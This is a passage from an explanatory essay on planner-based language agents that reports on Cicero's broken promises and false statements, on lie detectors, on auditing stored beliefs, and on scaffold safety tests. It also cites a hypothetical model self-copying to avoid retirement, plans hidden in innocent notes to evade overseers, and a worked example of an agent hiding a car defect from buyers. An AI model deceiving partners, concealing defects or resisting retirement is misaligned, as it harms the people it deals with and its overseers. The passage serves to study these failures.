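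The promise clearly misled England, but the order of the messages does not prove what Cicero planned when it made the promise. Cicero recomputed its plan after every message, so it could have switched to supporting England during that conversation and switched back afterwards. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that this is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception, arguing that what matters is how the messages and moves affected the other player.

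The promise could also have been false when Cicero sent it, because the language model sometimes wrote messages that contradicted the plan it was given, and the intent filter missed some of them. Or the promise may have been about a later turn. Brown and colleagues explain that the planner chose moves only for the current turn, while a model that imitates human players filled in the later ones. The filter also checked messages only against the current turn's move, so nothing tested whether Cicero was likely to keep a promise about a later turn.

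Cicero also remarked to Germany that England believed it had Cicero's support. This sounds like part of a plan to deceive England, but the language model could have picked it up from the messages to England, since it could see Cicero's conversations with all six other players. An investigator would need a record of the plan behind each message, as well as the transcript, to tell which explanation is right.

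In the same game, Cicero and England agreed to keep their units out of a demilitarized zone. Cicero soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. This fits Meta's account of a changed plan more easily, but it still fails Park and colleagues' second condition. Cicero had no list of agreements to honor. The deal remained only in the message history, where it gave the promised moves a small advantage in the planner's calculation.

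In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia after agreeing not to. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take easy gains in Turkey and then betray it. The attack broke a promise, but it is unclear whether the explanation was true. The planner did predict Russia's moves, so a predicted betrayal may have influenced the attack. But Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that intents gave Cicero little control over how it explained its actions. The language model could have produced a reason a human player might give, whether or not it matched the planner's calculation.

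The last example is a false statement. After a ten-minute outage, a player asked Cicero where it had been, and it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The planner had no part in this, because intents contain only moves. The language model had learned from human players, who often mention their personal lives. Brown and colleagues knew that it invented such details and blocked messages containing any of roughly 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet", but this message got through.

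Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. Cicero's developers didn't tell players about the AI for a similar reason. In an earlier experiment without conversation, some players had tried to identify the bot so that they could attack it.

### What Cicero left unsaid

A player can also mislead by saying nothing. *We need to talk about Cicero* compares two people who back out of a plan to share an apartment, one who has already signed for another place and hides it, and one who unexpectedly gets a dream job in another town. The post argues that a person who changes plans in good faith gives warning as soon as possible, and that Cicero never did. It also calls Park and colleagues' second condition too strict, because that condition would count even a change of plan with fair warning as dishonest.

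Cicero's design made it unlikely to warn a player it had decided to let down. A separate model decided when to write and to whom, using the board and the conversations but not the intents. Brown and colleagues added a rule that made Cicero contact a player when its first plan for the turn involved cooperating with them. They describe no similar rule for a player Cicero had decided to let down. Even if the language model had written a warning, the value filter might have rejected it, because a player who expects an attack can defend against it.

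In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) attribute Cicero's deception to this filter. They write that when Cicero's plan is hostile, the filter rejects messages that would reveal it, and the remaining messages sound cooperative. They count a system as deceptive if it leads someone to accept a claim that the system itself does not act on as true, even if it has no intention to lie. They conclude that the deception resulted from goal-directed negotiation in a game that penalizes players for revealing hostile plans, and was not a design goal.

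Their account explains more than Meta's because it includes messages that mislead without stating anything false. But it overstates the value filter's role. That filter acted only occasionally, and a false promise could get through only if the language model wrote one and the intent filter failed to catch it. The value filter could then favor that promise if it made the other player easier to attack.

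Starace and colleagues also describe the deception as unanticipated, which is only partly true. Cicero's developers did not set out to make it give false promises, but they built the value filter to keep its plans secret. Brown and colleagues compare this to Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a player should not honestly announce that they will play Rock.

Honesty was also partly a practical choice. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Adam Lerer, another member of the team, as saying they abandoned deception partly because Cicero reasoned poorly about how much a lie would damage later cooperation. The same post quotes the writer Gwern, who argues that honesty is a property of a whole system, so parts that are each honest can still produce deceptive behavior together.

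### Counting broken commitments

A few examples cannot show how often Cicero broke its word. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the other seats. In total, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. Unlike the people in Meta's games, these players knew they would face a bot. They marked which of their own messages were lies and which messages they received seemed to be lies.

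A program extracted the moves described in each message and compared them with the sender's orders. If *a* is a move that a player commits to in a message, and *A* is the set of orders that the player finally submits that turn, the formula is:

BC(a, A) = 1 if a is not in A, and 0 if it is

A value of 1 means a broken commitment. Agreeing to someone else's proposal also counts as a commitment, so if Germany agrees to move to Sweden but attacks Norway instead, the value is 1. Motive is not part of the formula, so lies, changes of plan and mistakes all count equally.

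| Sender | Recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | Human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.57% |
| Human | Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Human | Human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

By this count, Cicero broke its word to people less often than they broke theirs. Yet people thought that 14.4% of Cicero's messages to them were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people.

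Players were usually wrong when they suspected a lie from another person. They suspected 162 messages from other people, but the senders had marked only five of those as lies. Players may have distrusted Cicero because they knew bots were present and became fairly good at recognizing it. Cicero may also have made false or confused statements about things other than its own moves, and the formula would not count these.

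People lied to Cicero more often than to each other. They marked about 5.3% of their messages to Cicero as lies (273 messages), compared with about 2.0% of their messages to other people (45 messages). The paper gives lower figures, 3.7% and 0.6%, because it divides each count by the total number of messages people sent.

Some human players also did what Meta said Cicero did. In one game, the person playing France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and then moved into Burgundy.

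### How much the detector's errors matter

An expert check of about 4,800 messages showed that the detector made many mistakes. Of the 39 messages it flagged, 20 were real cases and 19 were false alarms, and it missed 8 other real cases. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that were real cases, was 20/39, or 0.51. Its recall, the share of real cases that it flagged, was 20/28, or 0.71.

If the detector was equally accurate for people and Cicero, its errors change the rates but not the ranking. Multiplying each rate by 0.51/0.71 gives about 0.55% for Cicero's messages to people, 0.88% for people's messages to Cicero, and 1.1% for messages between people.

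But the detector may not have been equally accurate for Cicero's messages and people's, and 28 real cases are too few to tell. Suppose its precision was 0.60 for Cicero's messages and 0.35 for people's. Before adjusting for missed cases, Cicero's rate toward people would be 0.46% and people's rate toward Cicero would be 0.43%, so the difference would nearly disappear. The error could also go the other way, because the detector looks back only one message and so misses promises that people work out over a long conversation.

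Counting broken commitments per message also favors players who write a lot. Each Cicero player sent about 205 messages per game, while each human player sent about 107. The detector found almost the same number of broken commitments per player per game, 1.3 for Cicero and 1.4 for people.

The formula also misses some of the behavior that Park and colleagues criticized. It covers specific moves in the current turn, so it cannot detect that a player has accepted an alliance in bad faith. If Austria agrees not to attack Russia and attacks several turns later, the formula does not count the attack.

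### Winning without persuading

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It filled 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. But it was less persuasive than people. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient made the suggested move and had not planned it before the conversation. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts.

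Cicero's messages also had little effect on how well it did against other copies of itself. In 180 such games, the researchers gave some copies full language, some only information about moves, and some random messages from old games. These differences had no significant effect on how many supply centers the copies won, whereas playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers.

The detector found few contradictions between Cicero's messages and its own moves. Jonathan May, who worked on the study, makes a stronger claim than these counts support when he says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero's messages are "not reflective of what it's actually doing". The messages could match the moves and still do little to help Cicero win.

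### Language models without a planner

General-purpose language models appear to break promises much more often than Cicero. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, each tested model played France in eight games without a separate planner. One copy of GPT-4o identified the model's promises, and another judged whether the model's next orders kept them. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. This share depended heavily on the type of promise.

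| Model | Defense, such as non-aggression | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support for another unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

*Democratizing Diplomacy* suggests that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom. But some of these broken promises may be mistakes. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but keeping a promise to support another unit requires a correct order. The models often got support orders wrong, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The judging was also imprecise, as three versions of the judge agreed only moderately in a test on 50 messages, scoring 0.5 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

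These figures are shares of promises, whereas Cicero's are shares of all messages, most of which probably promise nothing. When Wongkamjan and colleagues had people label 8,878 messages or parts of messages from human games, only 598 described a move completely. If the same proportion held for Cicero, its 0.76% of messages to people would be about 11% of those that described a complete move. This rough conversion still puts Cicero well below 35%. However, the opponents, the negotiation rules and how promises were judged all differed, so the comparison does not show that the planner caused the gap.

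Newer language models also break promises often in simpler games. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), frontier models acted differently from what they had publicly announced 56.6% of the time on average. This rate is more comparable to the one for general-purpose models in Diplomacy, because it counts promises instead of messages. It also depends on how much each game rewards players for departing from their announcements, and some departures can benefit everyone.

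### When the plan changes

In Meta's expert ratings, the clearest benefit of Cicero's planner was that messages matched the current plan better. None of these studies tested whether intents made Cicero keep more promises. Testing that would require games against people with and without intents, counting broken commitments the same way in both.

Cicero's design did little to make it keep a promise after its plan changed. A belief-desire-intention agent would have needed a stated reason to drop the old plan, but Cicero played its latest plan even if it had promised something else.

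A developer could store each promise with its recipient and the turn it applies to. If the planner later selected a different move, Cicero would have to keep the promise or tell the recipient before the turn ended that it was withdrawing the promise. The value filter would have to allow that warning even when Cicero lost the advantage of surprise by sending it.

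## What a separate component lets an auditor check

A record of the plan behind each message would settle much of the dispute over Cicero's promises. Added components can supply such records because they have to store their beliefs, payoffs or predictions before using them. But a stored record explains a decision only if everything that mattered to the decision passed through the component, changing the record would change the action, and a person can understand what the record contains.

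A component's record can influence an agent's action without including everything else that influenced it. The car-selling agent might lower its price because of the tracker's estimate, then lower it further because the buyer sounded impatient, which the tracker does not store. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) makes a related distinction about a model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT), between why the model acted and which steps it took. A full list of a planner's steps would not show why someone set a payoff at 9 instead of 4.

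### Four kinds of record

The table of role probabilities in Gao and colleagues' Werewolf tracker is easy to read, since anyone can understand a 57% chance that a player is a werewolf. It does worse on completeness and influence. The agents also read the conversation themselves, so the table leaves out some of what they act on, and only about 21% of their actions matched its top belief when both sides saw it. GRAIL's coded voting rule guarantees that its probabilities influence the vote, but those probabilities come mostly from a neural network, so an auditor can see that the agent suspected Carol but not why.

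An auditor can read a payoff matrix, and the matrix influences what the agent does if the agent must play the solver's move. But the matrix is incomplete, because it does not determine which equilibrium the solver picks when a game has several, as the game of firm and soft does. The auditor also can't see the reasons for the numbers, such as a language model's assumption that other customers are easy to find, unless the scaffold saves them separately.

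A learned value function is not readable. Cicero's might put a player's expected score at 21% in one position and 15% in another. Those numbers affect which move Cicero picks, but they do not show which features of the board account for the difference. They also leave out anything the players have said to each other, because the network receives no messages.

An auditor can read each branch of a tree of simulated conversations like a short script, though few people would read hundreds of branches for every message. The main problem is that the tree is incomplete. It shows that the simulated listener agreed to donate, but not what led the language model to write that reply. GDP-Zero's tree of move types also doesn't explain the final wording, and SocialDreamer can send a message that it never scored.

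### Changing one belief and running the agent again

Reading a log is not enough to establish influence. In Wang's poker experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes wrote out the right rule and then broke it. An auditor can test for influence by changing the record and watching the action. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, propose interventions as one of three ways to test how well a monitor can follow a model's written reasoning. For an added component, the test has five steps:

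1. Freeze the situation just before the decision, by saving the conversation, the stored beliefs, the payoffs and the exact version of every part.
2. Run the agent many times from that point with nothing changed, to see how much its choice varies by chance.
3. Alter one stored belief or payoff, and work out which action the planner should now recommend.
4. Run the altered version the same number of times.
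5. Compare how often the agent took each action.

Suppose the car-selling agent's planner puts its recommendation into the prompt as advice. In the log, the stored probability that the buyer knows about the cheaper car is 60%, and the recommended price and the offer are both $8,000. The agent appears to have acted on its belief. An auditor then runs the decision 200 times at each of three values of that probability. The results in this table are invented.

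| Stored chance that the buyer knows | Planner's recommendation | Offers of $7,600 | Offers of $8,000 | Offers of $8,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $8,500 | 10 | 176 | 14 |
| 60% (original) | $8,000 | 12 | 180 | 8 |
| 100% | $7,600 | 17 | 177 | 6 |

An agent that followed the planner would have switched to $8,500 or $7,600 in nearly every altered run. This agent offered $8,000 at least 88% of the time whatever the tracker contained, and the small shifts could be due to chance. The original log looked sensible only because the model's usual price happened to match the recommendation.

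The edit has to be large enough to change which offer is best. With the payoffs in the car example, $8,000 is the best offer for any probability between about 44% and 92%. Raising the stored figure from 60% to 80% should therefore leave the offer at $8,000, even if the agent follows the planner exactly.

An agent may also have a good reason to keep its offer the same after the auditor edits the record. The auditor left the conversation unchanged, so it still contains the buyer's remark about having seen "a few others", which gives the model grounds to doubt a record that puts the probability at 0%. The auditor can rewrite the remark to fit the altered belief and run the test again. If the offer now changes, the model was relying on its own reading of the conversation, and the tracker's record does not explain the price.

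A large shift would show that the record influences the action, but not that the record is complete. Changing one value at a time can also miss a belief that the scaffold stores twice, for example in the tracker and in a memory summary, because the unaltered copy may keep the action the same. Shuffling the beliefs among the players, as Gao and colleagues proposed, would test a whole table at once.

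### The case for readable beliefs and plans

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that agents built from readable beliefs and plans are easier to oversee than agents trained end to end. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town where each resident is a language model with a file of sentences listing its observations, goals and plans. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day asking people for their votes.

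The scaffold's code gives the stored beliefs and goals to the language model when requesting a plan, and the plan then guides the agent's actions. An overseer can read the stored text to see what the agent is trying to achieve and how, and a less capable AI system could search the files automatically for dangerous plans. The overseer also needs to know the code, because it determines what each sentence does and could in principle do the opposite of a stored instruction.

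Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the language model itself is still hard to interpret. They compare it to the neurons in a human brain. Neurons are also hard to interpret, but people routinely explain one another's behavior by citing beliefs and desires. Their argument requires only that the agents behave as if they had real beliefs.

They think the benefit could be very large. They start from an earlier estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe from losing control of human-level AI, and lower it to 0.05% in one illustrative calculation and 1.9% in a more cautious one. Part of this reduction comes from readability and part from being able to state goals in ordinary language. The size of each reduction is their own judgement, not an experimental result.

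The main objection is that the language model can reason in ways the record doesn't show. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the example of a future model that is asked to plan a Valentine's Day party and writes a plan that secretly serves its own goals. They reply that the model isn't told that its answers control an agent, so it has no reason to mislead and doesn't know how to steer the agent. Its weights also stay fixed while the agent runs, so it would have to store any long-term scheme in the agent's memory, where an overseer could read it. As further protection, an older model could grade each plan for danger, or the agent could act only when ten copies of the model recommend the same plan.

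The reply about memory is the stronger one, because having to store plans in notes that an overseer can read makes a long secret scheme harder to carry out. But an innocent-looking note such as "mention Saturday again" might carry a meaning that the overseer would miss. The reply also doesn't cover a single decision that the model makes from the current conversation alone. The claim that the model has no information that it is controlling an agent no longer fits most agents, because their prompts describe the tools they can use.

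Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider evidence that models' explanations can omit what influenced them. In an earlier experiment, a hint in the prompt, such as the user saying "I think the answer is (B)", changed the answers of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, but their written reasoning never mentioned the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond that an agent's prompts would not contain such hints, and that GPT-4 did not make the same mistake when they tried it. In a negotiation, however, the other side writes part of the prompt, and a buyer who says "we both know it's worth $7,000" is giving the model this kind of hint. A commenter on their Alignment Forum post similarly noted that they did not discuss attacks on the underlying model.

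Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that it will become harder to monitor as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a similar trend. External records are therefore more attractive, because the scaffold can save a belief or a payoff even if the model writes no reasoning. But a model that can make decisions without writing out its reasoning can also make them without using the tracker.

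### Seven parts outside the model

Upreti and colleagues propose moving much more of an agent's knowledge into external records. They use "world model" to mean everything the agent tracks about its task and surroundings, and divide it into seven parts.

| Part | What it contains | Proposed external form |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Facts about the world | A graph of linked facts |
| Tools and actions | What each action requires, what it does and how reliable it is | A specification in a formal planning language |
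| Environment | How the surroundings respond to actions | A state machine or a learned model |
| Self-model | The agent's abilities, limits and uncertainty | A register of capabilities |
| Other agents | What users, other agents and adversaries know or want | An explicit model of each one |
| Task | What the user intends, as distinct from the literal request | A goal specification that the agent keeps up to date |
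| Causes | What would happen if something were different | A causal graph |

At each step, the agent would copy the relevant entries into a temporary working model, reason from them, and write any corrections back. The language model would propose actions, and the symbolic parts would check them before the agent acted. The design is meant to fix a common fault, in which an agent receives a result that contradicts its earlier beliefs and rewords it until it seems to agree with them.

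In the car sale, the 60% estimate would go in the model of other agents and the $7,000 minimum in the task specification. But none of the seven parts is specifically a list of the agent's own promises, and Cicero had no such list either. To record a promise to hold the car until Saturday, a designer would have to add a separate part or put the promise in the task specification.

Upreti and colleagues propose testing an agent by changing one thing in a task, such as a tool's error message, and comparing its behavior with and without the change. This resembles the intervention test, but alters what the agent receives rather than what it has stored. They caution that artificial changes may not resemble real use, and that such tests miss gradual drift and the model's internal states. They predict that agents with explicit world models will do better on the proposed measures, but they have not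 run the experiment, and they allow that an agent without symbolic parts could do just as well.

### Checking an inferred intention with logic

A theorem prover is a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from stated assumptions. Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Latent Intentions*, gave one to agents playing a word game. Five of the six players receive the same word, such as "Earl Grey tea", and the spy receives a similar one, such as "Ceylon tea". Nobody, including the spy, knows at the start who the spy is. Each player describes their word in one sentence, without lying, and then everyone votes on whom to eliminate.

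To assess another player, the agent's language model treats that player's descriptions as facts and adds general rules about the world. It translates both into code for the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL, which searches for a proof that the descriptions imply the agent's own word. If the prover finds none, that is some evidence that the player holds the other word. The language model uses these results to infer who the spy is, then votes.

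The researchers compared this agent with one that inferred the other players' roles without a prover and one that went straight to a description or vote. Each agent played 240 games as the spy. The agent with the prover won 41 (17.08%), the agent that only inferred roles won 33 (13.75%), and the simplest won 23 (9.58%). The difference between the top two could easily be due to chance. The comparison also favored the agent with the prover, because each type played only against the other two, so the agent with the prover never faced an opponent that had one.

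The prover checks the steps of an argument but not the assumptions, which the language model writes. In one example from the paper, the model wrote that a tea often infused with bergamot is "more likely" to be Earl Grey than Ceylon. The formal version of this claim says that any such tea is Earl Grey and is not Ceylon. The prover would accept that rule and reason correctly from it, even though the rule turns a likelihood into a certainty. A missing proof is also only weak evidence against a conclusion, because the model may have left out a rule that the proof needed.

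An auditor can at least read each assumption and find an error like this one, which would be much harder inside a neural network. But the record does not fully explain the vote, because the language model makes the final choice and can give the prover's results any weight. The method also depends on the ban on lying. In Werewolf or a real negotiation, people's statements may contradict one another, and in standard logic a contradiction lets a prover derive any conclusion.

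### Finding offers that are too good to be true

An auditor can learn something by comparing a value function's outputs for different actions, even though its inner workings are unreadable. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Cicero's value function this way to flag deceptive proposals by other Diplomacy players. Some of the same researchers had earlier counted Cicero's broken commitments.

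Their detector, CTRL-D, first translates a message into the moves that the sender requests and promises. It then calculates what each side could expect if it made different moves. Suppose Austria asks Italy for support and promises something in return. With invented expected scores, the possibilities might look like this:

| Italy's move | Austria's move | Italy's expected score | Austria's expected score |
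|---|---|---|---|
| Its own plan | As promised | 15% | not needed |
| As Austria asked | As promised | 18% | not needed |
| As Austria asked | Betrays Italy | 11% | 20% |
| Its own plan | Betrays Italy | not needed | 14% |

The detector calculates three differences. "Bait" is what Italy gains by agreeing if Austria keeps its promise, here 18 − 15 = 3 points. "Switch" is what Italy loses if it agrees and Austria betrays it, 18 − 11 = 7 points. "Edge" is what Austria gains from Italy's agreement if Austria breaks its promise, 20 − 14 = 6 points. A small neural network combines these differences with a numerical summary of the message's wording and predicts whether the message is a lie.

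The researchers used records of 12 games in which people had marked their own lies. They trained the detector on about 1,800 messages and tested it on 1,000 others, 80 of which were lies. They compared the detector with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, which they gave the message, the board and the moves that Cicero expected the sender to make.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
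| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| CTRL-D, with translations corrected by hand | 0.960 | 0.300 |
| Llama, judging whether the message is deceptive | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama, comparing promised moves with expected ones | 0.147 | 0.065 |

CTRL-D caught 19 lies, missed 61 and raised one false alarm. When Llama judged messages directly, it caught more than half of the lies but flagged 45.5% of all messages, including 412 true ones. Only 9.5% of the messages it flagged were lies, which is barely better than flagging at random, since 8% of all messages were lies. Llama tended to treat any difference from Cicero's expected moves as a sign of deception, although a player usually has several reasonable moves. A stronger language model might avoid this mistake.

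Of the lies that CTRL-D missed, 41 contained no explicit proposal that it could translate into moves. These included false excuses and false professions of loyalty, which a value function for moves cannot assess. Its only false alarm was a promise by Germany not to interfere with a Russian attack. Germany could have gained in the short term by breaking that promise, but kept it. The three differences measure the incentive to deceive, which an honest sender can also have.

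Wongkamjan and colleagues also tried the detectors on Meta's much larger collection of games, where nobody had marked the lies. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages with a precision of 0.727, compared with 0.282 for Llama's comparison of moves. Human reviewers judged the flagged messages by checking promises against final orders, so an honest change of plan could count as a lie. The experiments also don't show how much the value function contributed, because CTRL-D read the wording of the messages and had trained on labeled lies.

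An auditor could make the same comparison for an agent's own proposals, flag the promises the agent stood to gain most by breaking, and check whether it kept them. A developer could also misuse the detector by training an agent to write proposals that the detector does not flag. Wongkamjan and colleagues warn that their work may help future systems hide deception.

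## Which value judgements move out of the language model

Payoffs and role probabilities are easier to read than a neural network, but that helps only if somebody examines the judgements behind them. There is an argument that this often won't happen:

1. In many agents, an added component selects the action and the language model puts it into words.
2. The component's payoffs, starting probabilities, weights and filters come from its designers or from separate training.
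3. Developers aim most safety training and testing at the language model.
4. Choices about honesty and fairness can therefore escape that training and testing.

### A seller who might hide a defect

Suppose an agent is selling a car with a failing gearbox, and the buyer hasn't asked about it. The agent's planner assigns a value of 4 to a sale with the defect disclosed and 6 to a sale with it concealed. If the agent conceals the defect, there is a 20% chance that the buyer finds out and complains, which subtracts a penalty P from the value of the sale.

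disclose: 4

conceal: 6 − 0.2 × P

The agent conceals the defect unless P is over 10, so whoever sets P decides whether the agent is honest. The language model only receives an instruction to close the sale without mentioning the gearbox. It can do this in a friendly message in which every sentence is true. If asked whether a seller should mention a failing gearbox, the same model would probably answer yes.

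Setting P to the cost of a refund is a value judgement, because it means the buyer's loss counts only when the seller has to pay for it.

The 20% chance of having to pay, *q*, matters as much as the penalty, *P*. The agent conceals the defect whenever *q* × *P* is less than 2. With *P* at 12, it discloses the defect if *q* is 20%, when concealment is worth 3.6, and conceals it if *q* is 10%, when concealment is worth 4.8. The agent would therefore tell a mechanic about the gearbox and hide it from a buyer who knows little about cars. It treats inexperienced buyers worse because the payoff function counts only the seller's losses and the world model correctly predicts who will complain, even though nobody wrote a rule to do so.

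### Where the judgements sit

This example assumes that the language model must follow the planner. If the planner only gave advice, a model with good safety training might mention the gearbox anyway, just as Gao and colleagues' Werewolf agents often departed from their tracker's top belief.

Some judgements also move to another language model instead of into code. In the negotiation agent ASTRA, GPT-4o decides at each turn how much the partner's points should count. Its safety training might influence that number, but the number is a setting for an optimizer, and choosing it is very different from deciding whether to mislead someone.

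| System | Judgement | Who made it | What people tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| FishBargain | Warning that an item may sell out is an acceptable tactic | Its developers | Deals closed |
| GDP-Zero | The goal is a donation | Its developers | Ratings from people who talked to it, including for manipulation |
| MultiMind | Avoiding suspicion counts and truth does not | Its developers | Games won and votes received |
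| Gao and colleagues' tracker | How much a distrusted player's word counts | The researchers, by hand | Village wins and the accuracy of its suspicions |
| CSP4SDG | Every direct claim about a role gets the same large weight | The researchers | Accuracy after multiplying or dividing the weights by four |
| Gemp and colleagues' solver | How much a conversation was worth to each player | PaLM 2 | Errors on exchanges with known outcomes |
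| ASTRA | How much the partner's points count | GPT-4o, at each turn | Points for each side and experts' ratings of strategy |
| Cicero | How much a promise counts and which messages reveal too much | Meta's team | Scores, experts' ratings of messages, and broken promises |

Developers tested these systems mostly for success at the task. Xu and colleagues, who built CSP4SDG, and Gemp and colleagues also checked the numbers. Tests of honesty were rarer. The closest were GDP-Zero's ratings for manipulation and outside researchers' count of Cicero's broken promises. The judgements in the table had therefore received some testing, but few of the tests would have caught a planner that hides a defect from the buyers least likely to complain.

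### Testing the same models inside scaffolds

Developers could rely on tests of the language model if its behavior stayed the same inside a scaffold. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested this with February 2026 versions of six models. The models answered largely the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers. The questions covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones.

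The first scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, such as a calculator. The second had another copy of the model criticize the answer, which the first copy could then revise once. The third, called map-reduce, had the model split each question into smaller ones, answer them separately and combine the results. The table shows the share of safe answers when models responded directly, then the change in percentage points with each scaffold.

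| Model | Direct | Reasoning with tools | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy questions) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All six | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

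On average, the first two scaffolds made almost no difference, while map-reduce led to one more unsafe answer in every 14. But these averages combine large changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%, and a developer could not have predicted either change from map-reduce's average effect.

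Much of the damage from map-reduce seems to come from the question format. Most questions were multiple choice, but the copies of the model that answered the smaller questions rarely saw the answer options. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions about bias and truthfulness, which restored 103 of the 173 safe answers lost across five models, or about 60%. The share restored was 91% for Claude Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4.

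That 60% is only a rough estimate of the share of the loss due to format, because putting the options back also changed the instructions. Gringras concludes that the experiment cannot cleanly separate the effect of format from that of reasoning.

Question format also affects results when models have no scaffold. In a separate experiment, models gave non-sycophantic answers to 33.7% of multiple-choice questions and 53.3% of open-ended versions of the same questions. The bias score was 94.3% with multiple-choice questions and 99.2% with open-ended ones. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so part of the difference may come from the change in scoring method.

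In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of calls to the model the same and changed only how insistently the scaffold instructed it to look for bias. The mildest instructions changed accuracy on the bias questions by less than 4 points from the direct baseline. The most insistent lowered it for all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points. When the passage contained the answer, the share of responses saying the model could not tell rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. Whoever wrote that instruction had decided how suspicious the agent should be, and a test of the model alone would not have revealed the effect.

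The scaffolds tested in *Safety Under Scaffolding* have no game solver or payoff function, and copies of the same language model make every judgement. The results therefore show that safety scores can change inside a scaffold, but they don't measure how much a planner's payoffs would change an agent's honesty. They also count against treating every scaffold as dangerous, because the type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in answers, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%.

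Gringras used Claude Opus 4.6 to build much of the testing software, which could have favored that model. Without Opus 4.6's answers, the average loss from map-reduce was 5.6 points instead of 7.3.

### Answering questions and acting

Most of Gringras's tests still consisted of short questions with fixed answers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are a poor guide to what an agent will do. In their example, a model answering a questionnaire reads that it will be retired tomorrow and could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. A real agent working at a company would see lunch plans, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about a new model and a list of files. It would have to work out for itself that it was being replaced and could do something about it.

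Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify four differences between a model answering a questionnaire and a model acting as an agent. The agent receives longer and messier information, can take far more actions, gets feedback over many steps, and reasons in ways that depend on its scaffold. A questionnaire predicts an agent's behavior only if none of these differences matters much. Adding a planner increases the last difference, because the language model may no longer do the reasoning that leads to the action.

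Some of the evidence Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite supports this directly. In some experiments, models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out as agents. In another experiment, standard training with human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not when it acted as an agent. Other evidence is weaker because it shows only that scaffolds make models more capable. A scaffold that helps a model solve more arithmetic puzzles may leave its honesty unchanged. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and say it is still an open question how well questionnaires predict behavior.

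They apply the same argument to safety training, which mostly rewards good replies to short prompts. Developers could train models inside a scaffold instead, but other companies build most of the scaffolds the models run in.

The language model could still act as a safeguard by refusing to voice a harmful plan. To test this, researchers could tell a model to close the car sale without mentioning the gearbox, then count how often it refuses or mentions the gearbox anyway. They could compare this with how often the same model discloses the defect when it makes the decision itself. The published evaluations of the systems in the table above do not include such a test.

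Related experiments gave mixed results. In Li, Lin and colleagues' study of recommendation letters, safety-trained models showed some resistance to concealing information, though the researchers found a way around it. The finding that models refused harmful requests in conversation but carried them out as agents also suggests that a model may stop refusing once it is placed in a scaffold.

A language model can object only to what it has information about. If the car-selling agent's model received only a short code for the agent's next move, as in He and colleagues' bargaining system, it would receive no information about the gearbox and so would have no reason to refuse.

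### The case for an explicit objective

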